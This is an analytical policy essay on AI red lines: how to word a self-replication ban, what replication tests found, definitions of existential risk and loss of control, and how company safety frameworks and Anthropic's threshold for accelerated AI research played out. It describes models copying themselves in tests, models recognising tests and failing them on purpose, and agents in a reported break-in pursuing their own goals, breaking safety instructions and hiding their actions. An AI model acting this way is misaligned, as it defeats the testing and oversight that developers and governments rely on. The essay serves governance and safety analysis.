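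A ban on AI copying itself looks like one of the more promising red lines. Scientists from both leading countries have endorsed it, and few businesses need AI that can copy itself without permission. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes it as easier to define than power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions and results. However, what the ban covers still depends on how it is worded.

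The Beijing statement says that no system should "be able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance, and it counts creating new systems of similar or greater ability as copying. The Global Call's example would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Both limit capability. A behavioural version would forbid only the act of copying without approval. A still narrower version might forbid a system to start a copy of its own weights on computers outside its developer's control unless a named person has approved that copy.

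| What happens | Capability wording | Behavioural wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts ten helpers that run the same model on its developer's servers | Unclear | Unclear | Not crossed |
| A researcher tells a model to copy itself, and it does | Probably crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| A model with a different task copies itself inside its developer's sealed test | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
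| A model copies itself to a hacked server and keeps running | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

AI agents now routinely start helper agents, so a treaty against self-replication would have to distinguish this from replication or risk banning ordinary software. A ban on copies running where their developer can't reach them would make that distinction, but it would apply only once such a copy was running. A ban on the capability to make such copies would give earlier warning but lead to more argument about what a test shows.

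A ban on AI copying or improving itself without human approval is harder to apply to improvement than to copying. AI already helps to build its successors, usually on projects that people have approved in general terms. If that general approval is enough, the ban changes little, but if a person must understand and approve every improvement, it would slow frontier research a great deal.

Testers usually examine only whether a system can copy itself. The UK's AI Security Institute splits this into four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run on it, and keeping that copy running. A system that fails at any stage cannot spread by itself.

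Researchers at Fudan University announced in December 2024 that AI had already crossed the red line on self-replication. In ten trials each, a freely available model from Meta made a working copy of itself five times, and one from Alibaba did so nine times. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it had tested could do this, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

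A month later the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests covering all four stages. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model had a better than even chance of success on 15 of 20 task groups, but on only 9 in their hardest versions. Models could often rent computers or take weights from weakly protected storage, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. By the end of 2025, though, it reported that success rates on its tests had risen from about 5% to about 60% in two years.

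These results are compatible. The Fudan group gave the models their own weights, suitable tools and an instruction to replicate, and counted a second running copy as success. The British researchers wanted to know whether a model could complete every stage in the real world while people tried to stop it. The dispute was therefore mostly about what "self-replication" means. Even the Beijing wording doesn't settle it, since one can argue that the Fudan group's instruction was human approval and that its tools were human assistance.

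Neither set of tests showed that a model would copy itself without being asked. That evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a behavioural line, but not a capability line.

The figures are also old, and models have improved a great deal since the British tests. The Global Call's organisers cite experts who forecast in 2024 that AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents got into real outside systems, which is one way to obtain computing power. Current models may no longer fail where those of 2025 did.

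Suppose a treaty had banned the capability in 2024 and inspectors had accepted the Fudan result. Meta and Alibaba had already published the weights, so the treaty would have needed a response that was still useful after publication, such as a ban on publishing stronger models. If inspectors had preferred the British definition, they would have done nothing while success rates rose. Negotiators would need to choose the definition, the test and the response together, before there is a result that somebody wants to dispute.

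### Objections to red lines

Vague wording is the easiest common objection to answer, because other treaties work despite some vagueness. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, which covers new inventions, and also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to check. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad ban on self-replication with a list of test results that count as a breach. Experts could update the list as models change. The body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty has already begun listing ways people might misuse AI in its field.

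Missed capabilities are a more serious problem. A successful test shows that a model can do something, but a failed one may only mean that the testers used poor tools or gave up too soon. Governments can partly make up for this by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. If the red line is a model that can complete all four stages of replication, they could require developers to stop and report when a model completes three. This would cause some false alarms, and it still depends on testers finding most of what a model can do.

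Tests are even less reliable when models can recognise them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly can. If a system would cross a line in 1% of ordinary runs but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it would cross the line in only 0.1% of tests. A thousand tests would then have a 37% chance of finding nothing. If the system couldn't recognise tests, a thousand would almost certainly expose it. A system might also hide an ability by failing tests on purpose.

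Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, monitoring models in use, and looking inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is reliable yet. Monitoring also finds a violation only after it has begun, so it suits behaviours that people can still reverse. For a capability such as helping with biological weapons, the uncertainty is a reason to set the limit lower or to keep the weights under much tighter control.

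A developer can also approach a line in steps that each look harmless. If a rule required approval whenever a model made its successor more than 10% better, ten successive improvements of 9% would more than double the models' ability without any approval. Measuring against a fixed starting point closes that loophole, but companies can still argue, each time a model nears the limit, that the limit was too cautious. Those arguments are harder to resist if the same companies run the tests, which is a good reason to let an outside body hold the results and decide.

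Finally, drawing one line may make everything short of it look permitted. The ban on blinding lasers left armies free to develop other lasers. A company could answer criticism of a reckless release by saying it had crossed no red line, and governments that had signed an agreement might feel they had dealt with the problem. Supporters reply that red lines are only a minimum. Laws against murder do not make lesser violence legal, because other laws cover it, and liability, licensing and ordinary safety rules could do the same for AI. That reply works in countries that have such rules, but where the international red line was the only rule on advanced AI, companies would have good reason to treat it as their whole duty.

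## Whether a shared definition of existential risk is needed

One objection to both a halt and red lines is that states cannot jointly prevent existential risk unless they define it the same way. If one government fears human extinction and another mainly fears domination by a rival, they may want different limits and disagree about when to lift them. On this view, governments must agree on what counts as an existential risk before they negotiate anything else.

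### Four definitions

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term its usual meaning, a risk that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted existential risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity could recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, explains that a risk must affect everyone now alive and all future generations to count as existential on Bostrom's scale.

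In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It could happen through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

The two definitions mostly cover the same events, but Bostrom's wording is awkward for AI because an AI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Under his definition, the killing would be an existential catastrophe only if the AI's future were far less valuable than ours would have been. Ord's definition refers to humanity instead, although he includes any new kinds of moral agents that people might create.

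A third option is to count only extinction. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt considered this in a Future of Humanity Institute (2015) report on terminology, noting that everyone understands "extinction risk", while "existential risk" is jargon. But even extinction needs a definition. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

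The newest definition describes a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government, with no single disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even without any one great advance in AI. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all that work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted, and voting might not be enough to correct them.

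*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI companies need working power grids, chip factories and courts, and institutions that were failing people might fail the companies too.

### Three test cases

Suppose an engineered pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. In a second case, a dictator uses AI to permanently watch everyone and put down every revolt. In a third, companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI until people can no longer take them back.

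| Case | Extinction only | Bostrom and Ord | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills a tenth | No | No, if humanity recovers | No |
| Permanent dictatorship | No | Yes | Partly, since most people lose influence, but to a human ruler |
| Slow handover to AI | No, unless everyone eventually dies | Only if the future is permanently much worse | Yes, once people cannot reverse it |

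None of the four definitions clearly covers the pandemic, though every government would want to prevent it. An agreement limited to existential risk would therefore leave out one of the dangers governments are most likely to agree on.

The dictatorship is harder to classify, because nobody could tell at the start whether it would last ten years or a million. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that controls the world until a natural disaster kills everyone. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the natural disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, it happens when the regime takes over, which is more sensible.

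However, governments would probably disagree about which regimes belong in that category. Some American officials would see a world run from Beijing as a permanent dystopia, and some Chinese officials would say the same of a world run from Washington. Neither government is likely to sign a text that describes its success as a catastrophe. Extinction is probably the easiest definition for rivals to accept, but it excludes the pandemic and the dictatorship.

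### How lawmakers use numbers instead

American state legislators have avoided these questions by counting deaths, injuries and dollars. California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

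- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, contains the same definition. The original bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces the new term to California, where an earlier draft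 had also set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. No scientific finding separates 50 casualties from 100, so legislators could settle the number by bargaining.

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do to reduce it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

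California requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and the definition of catastrophic risk does not by itself require anyone to stop development.

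Of the three test cases, only the pandemic would clearly qualify, and only if a frontier model had contributed to it in one of the listed ways. A dictator could take power without any single incident that met the test, and both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government. A slow handover has no single incident. The same wording could also miss many deaths if they were spread across incidents. If a model helped with 1,000 attacks that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else, 40,000 people would die without any one attack passing the casualty limit.

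The numbers make the laws easier to apply and to pass, since a court can count casualties and a legislator who finds talk of extinction absurd can still vote for the bill. But a definition that puts 51 deaths in the same category as the end of humanity gives no guidance on how much to give up to prevent either. This matters little for a duty to file a report but a great deal for a halt, because no government would accept trillions of dollars in losses to avoid 51 deaths.

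The lead sponsors of these laws and a similar one in Illinois want more than the laws require. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They asked the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They did not define the catastrophe, and the companies could begin without a definition.

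### Loss of control without a casualty count

The European Union treats loss of control as a danger in itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks from their most advanced models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

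Under that definition, a developer whose model copies its own weights out of secure storage must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. In California, a theft or escape of weights is reportable on its own only if it causes death or bodily injury. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

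The code also comes closer to covering the dictatorship and the slow handover. When companies decide what else to assess, they must consider risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. One characteristic they consider is whether a risk is difficult or impossible to reverse. But they only have to consider these risks, and they set their own criteria for which ones are acceptable.

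The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all regions. On 21 September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it, and that all three had come together in a real system:

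- **A misaligned goal.** The system pursues something its developers did not want, such as a high score on a test by any available means.
- **The capability to pursue it.** The system can plan, write software and find weaknesses well enough to get what it is after.
- **An environment that allows it.** The system has access to tools, networks or other agents, and nobody stops it in time.

On this account, people can prevent the danger by removing any one condition. Alignment research aims to remove the first, a halt on frontier development limits the second, and better isolation and monitoring address the third. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether AI systems really have goals and still agree to keep untested agents off the internet.

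The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from the break-in. The more immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The first lesson calls for better security measures, but the second casts doubt on whether such measures will keep working once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it made no recommendations. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it cannot settle what the term means for weapons.

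| Text | What counts as loss of control | Harm required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Report within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | Report within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None | Risk assessment, with reports of particular incidents |
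| UN panel's brief | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | None | Nothing |

The European and UN definitions are close enough for diplomats to combine. Both depend on the word "reliably", but neither quantifies it. An agent that ignores one in a million instructions to stop might count as reliable in an office but not at a power station. Negotiators could borrow the definition but would still need a test and a pass mark for each setting.

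### How far experts disagree about the danger

Even people who accept the same definition give very different probabilities. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because failing to control AI is only one way the outcome could happen. This discrepancy suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that the wording strongly affected their answers.

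The 2022 forecasting tournament separated catastrophe from extinction. Its organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, much like the pandemic above. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of it causing extinction at 3%. The superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting other events, gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The estimates differed by a factor of about four to six between the two definitions, and by about six to eight between the two groups.

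A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought 11 people who were worried about AI together with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they had begun, with medians of about 20% and 0.1% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. But when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous and what counted as a disaster.

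Experts also tend to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, according to Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 21% of them had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid being shut down. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts who have never encountered the other side's main arguments.

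All these surveys predate the rapid progress of 2026, and some well-informed people are now very worried. In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the practice of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

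Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is for extinction, not takeover. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that he also considers current models low-risk. These judgements are compatible because his extinction estimate is about the successors to those models.

In *My views on “doom”* (2023), Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A government that asked him for "the risk" could have received either number, depending on which event he took it to mean.

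### The case against the existential framing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car crashes, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroid orbits. They say nobody has either for extinction by AI, so the estimates are opinions expressed as numbers.

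*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations adopted them slowly. It predicts that people will keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. It also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire. If governments restricted advanced AI to a few companies, those companies would gain power, and fewer independent groups would look for weaknesses. The paper favours making society resilient to many kinds of failure instead.

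Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the probabilities is hard to answer, and the survey results above support it. But unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low, and a government that rejects them all must still decide how cautious to be. Their expectation of slow change looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least inside the AI companies, where AI now does much of the work of building new AI. The July break-in can support either side, since they could point to the panel's finding about basic security and their critics could point to its finding about agents with goals of their own.

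Other critics call talk of extinction a distraction. When the 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it ignored harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential threats did not make participants less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time and may pass one AI bill instead of two.

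### Agreement for different reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people with such different views can still make rules together, because they often agree on a particular result without agreeing on the principle behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because it could be useful to medicine, another because its ecosystem depends on it, and a third because animals have rights. All three can support the same law, though they would probably never pass it if they first had to agree on why nature is valuable.

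Diplomats have agreed on larger subjects without agreeing on their reasons. While the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was in preparation, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed beliefs had drawn up a common list of rights. They told him they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the gap*. They argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about the distant future could support many of the same policies, and that open quarrels between them would weaken both groups.

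Some people with nearly opposite views of AI's future have still agreed on several points. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined Eli Lifland and others from the AI Futures Project, who expect superintelligence much sooner and fear it much more. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more open about their work, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI-driven AI research. They also agreed that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems, which is close to a red line.

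On a small scale, governments have cooperated on AI without a shared definition of existential risk. The United States and China agreed to keep nuclear launches under human control, and they could set up their AI dialogue while one called its subject "super intelligence" and the other "artificial intelligence". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gathered wide support in much the same way.

Sunstein recognised that such agreements may give little guidance in new cases. Suppose two governments ban AI from copying itself, one because it fears losing control and the other because it fears computer viruses. Then a model trains a successor with the same abilities but different weights. Because their reasons differ, the first government would want the ban to cover this, while the second might see it as ordinary software development.

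Governments' reasons for accepting a rule can also differ in strength. If the rule becomes harder to keep, the government with the weaker reason will want to leave first. This is a minor problem for a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, because governments give up almost nothing by keeping it. It is a serious problem for a halt, because every major party would need a reason strong enough to justify giving up frontier AI development for years. Those reasons could still differ, with one government fearing extinction and another fearing a rival's superintelligence.

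### Where a common definition is needed

Governments can ban a specific act without mentioning "existential risk" in the text. They do need to agree on what the act is and carefully define terms such as "launch decision" or "self-replication".

A rule that takes effect only after a certain event requires governments to agree on what counts as that event. If two governments promise to warn each other of every loss of control, but one uses California's standard and the other uses the EU's, an escaped model that hurt nobody would be an incident in one country and not in the other. Each might then accuse the other of hiding incidents or inventing them. The channel that Trump and Xi set up already has this problem, since neither government has publicly defined an incident. They could solve it by listing the events to report, such as any model running outside its developer's control, without agreeing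 on a definition of existential risk.

Lifting a limit is the hardest case, because people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether the danger is over. Suppose a treaty allows frontier development to resume once the risk of catastrophe falls below 1%. Government A initially estimates the risk at 50%, and government B at 5%. Researchers then produce a safety result that both governments consider ten times as likely if the next system is safe than if it is not. Each government should divide its odds of catastrophe by ten.

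| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 50% | 5% |
| After one result | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| After a second, equally strong result | 0.99% | 0.05% |

After the first result, B is entitled to resume by its own estimate, while A still sees a risk nine times too high. Both have been reasonable and honest. They could avoid the dispute by requiring two independent safety results of a stated strength instead of a probability.

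Two governments that expect to lift a halt one day would still have to agree on what the research results must show. If government A wants proof that people can keep control of the system, and government B also wants proof that A cannot use it to dominate B, no amount of alignment research will satisfy B. Under MIRI's draft treaty, B could then veto any relaxation of the halt. The two governments therefore need to settle before the halt begins which catastrophes it is meant to prevent, and whether domination by a rival is one of them.

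## Red lines already in force and what happened when they were reached

Companies and governments have put limits on AI into effect since 2023, and AI systems have already reached or crossed several of them. Useful questions about each limit are who set it, who decided whether it had been reached, what was supposed to happen then, and what did happen.

### How a company safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the levels they had named as intolerable. But each company chose its own levels, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

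A company writing a framework picks a danger, such as a model helping people make biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to make that danger much worse. Staff then test new models for that ability. If a model has it, or they can't rule it out, the company adds the safeguards listed in the framework before releasing the model. For the most serious dangers, it may have to add them before continuing development.

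Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below describe the versions published in 2025.

| Framework | Threshold | What should follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, probably because of AI | Better security, close monitoring of internal work, public risk reports | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
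| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a skilled engineer working as their assistant | Tighter security | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeds up substantially, or AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams | Tighter security and a safety review before wide use | Google's own governance bodies |

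If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have reached its threshold, while OpenAI would still be far from the threshold that requires a halt. All three frameworks also make allowances for competition. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind warns that its own compliance may depend on what the rest of the field does.

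The frameworks have had some success. Two companies have activated safeguards without being sure that their models had reached the threshold for them. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It activated the safeguards it had promised for that case, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. OpenAI did much the same when it released an agent two months later, because it could not rule out that the agent could help novices make such weapons.

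These safeguards were within Anthropic's means, but the company made them easier to meet. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it activated the safeguards, so it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not mainly come from stolen weights.

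Anthropic's original framework required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint", which called only for more testing and faster preparation. It had decided that this ability, at the original threshold, wasn't dangerous enough to justify the safeguards. That may have been correct, but a company that can revise a line as models approach it will struggle to convince outsiders that it did so for the right reason.

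### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original framework also contained something close to a conditional halt. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced the company's safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a complete rewrite without that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

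- **Nobody could tell when a model had reached a threshold.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to adopt safeguards too. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
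- **One company could not meet the later requirements alone.** The research organisation RAND describes the strongest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible", and thinks it would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have made the later requirements easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the framework. It now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own safety goals are public but not binding, and it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

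In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with honesty for openly withdrawing a promise rather than quietly breaking it. But he objects that the company will now release models based on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The companies use the same competition argument against stopping alone. Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. By the time it dropped the pledge, however, models were getting close to the levels at which keeping it might be hard. The pledge had not yet been tested. Anthropic admits in its policy that no case had arisen in which it would have had to pause while less careful rivals went ahead.

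The difficulty of measurement is a better reason, since a promise to stop at a point nobody can identify is hard to keep. But Anthropic dealt with this problem in May 2025 by adding safeguards while it was still unsure whether that point had been reached. It could have promised to pause under the same uncertainty, so the real obstacle is probably what it would lose by pausing.

The new version keeps two conditional promises to delay development. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, and will delay until it can.

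These promises suit a company in an assurance game, because Anthropic offers to be careful when it is clearly ahead or when everyone else is careful too. In practice, the promises may never apply. The leading American companies are so close together that clear evidence that nobody else is near would be hard to find, and a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

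In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It then paused briefly twice in the year it deleted the pledge, over the summer and from November. Without the pledge, the company did not have to meet any published condition before resuming.

### The threshold for accelerated research

The threshold in Anthropic's framework that bears most directly on recursive self-improvement is a doubling of the pace of progress. The framework gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms make it three times as effective, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. At double the pace, developers would make two years' progress in one year, multiplying effective computing power by 81.

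The doubling must be relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

On 8 July, Anthropic changed this definition so that the threshold is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its normal pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count this, because such a trend need not lead to further acceleration. The reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway progress, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach, four months before Anthropic announced that it had reached it.

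The announcement came after nine months of growing doubt. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". In May, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the company's first risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. This was partly because the report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, which had problems with its sample size and wording.

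Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, the company's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 equals about 11 days of progress at the old pace, which is far too small to measure.

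In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risks become high.

### What METR found

METR could compare the public and private versions because Anthropic had given it internal access. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, published on 5 November.

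METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

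When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, well short of a doubling. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, but METR could not determine which.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet do highly significant work by itself on the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers reported "signs of life".

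Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

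METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. A company can therefore influence an inspector it invites without asking for a different conclusion.

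Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and the framework, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and was surprised that anyone found the results surprising. He backed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see information that the public cannot.

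### What changed once Anthropic reached the threshold

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors in its 2 November share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

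METR's report came out between the two filings, and its team had been working inside the company since August. It is hard to know how much METR influenced the decision, because Anthropic had the same data and also had a legal duty to tell investors about serious risks.

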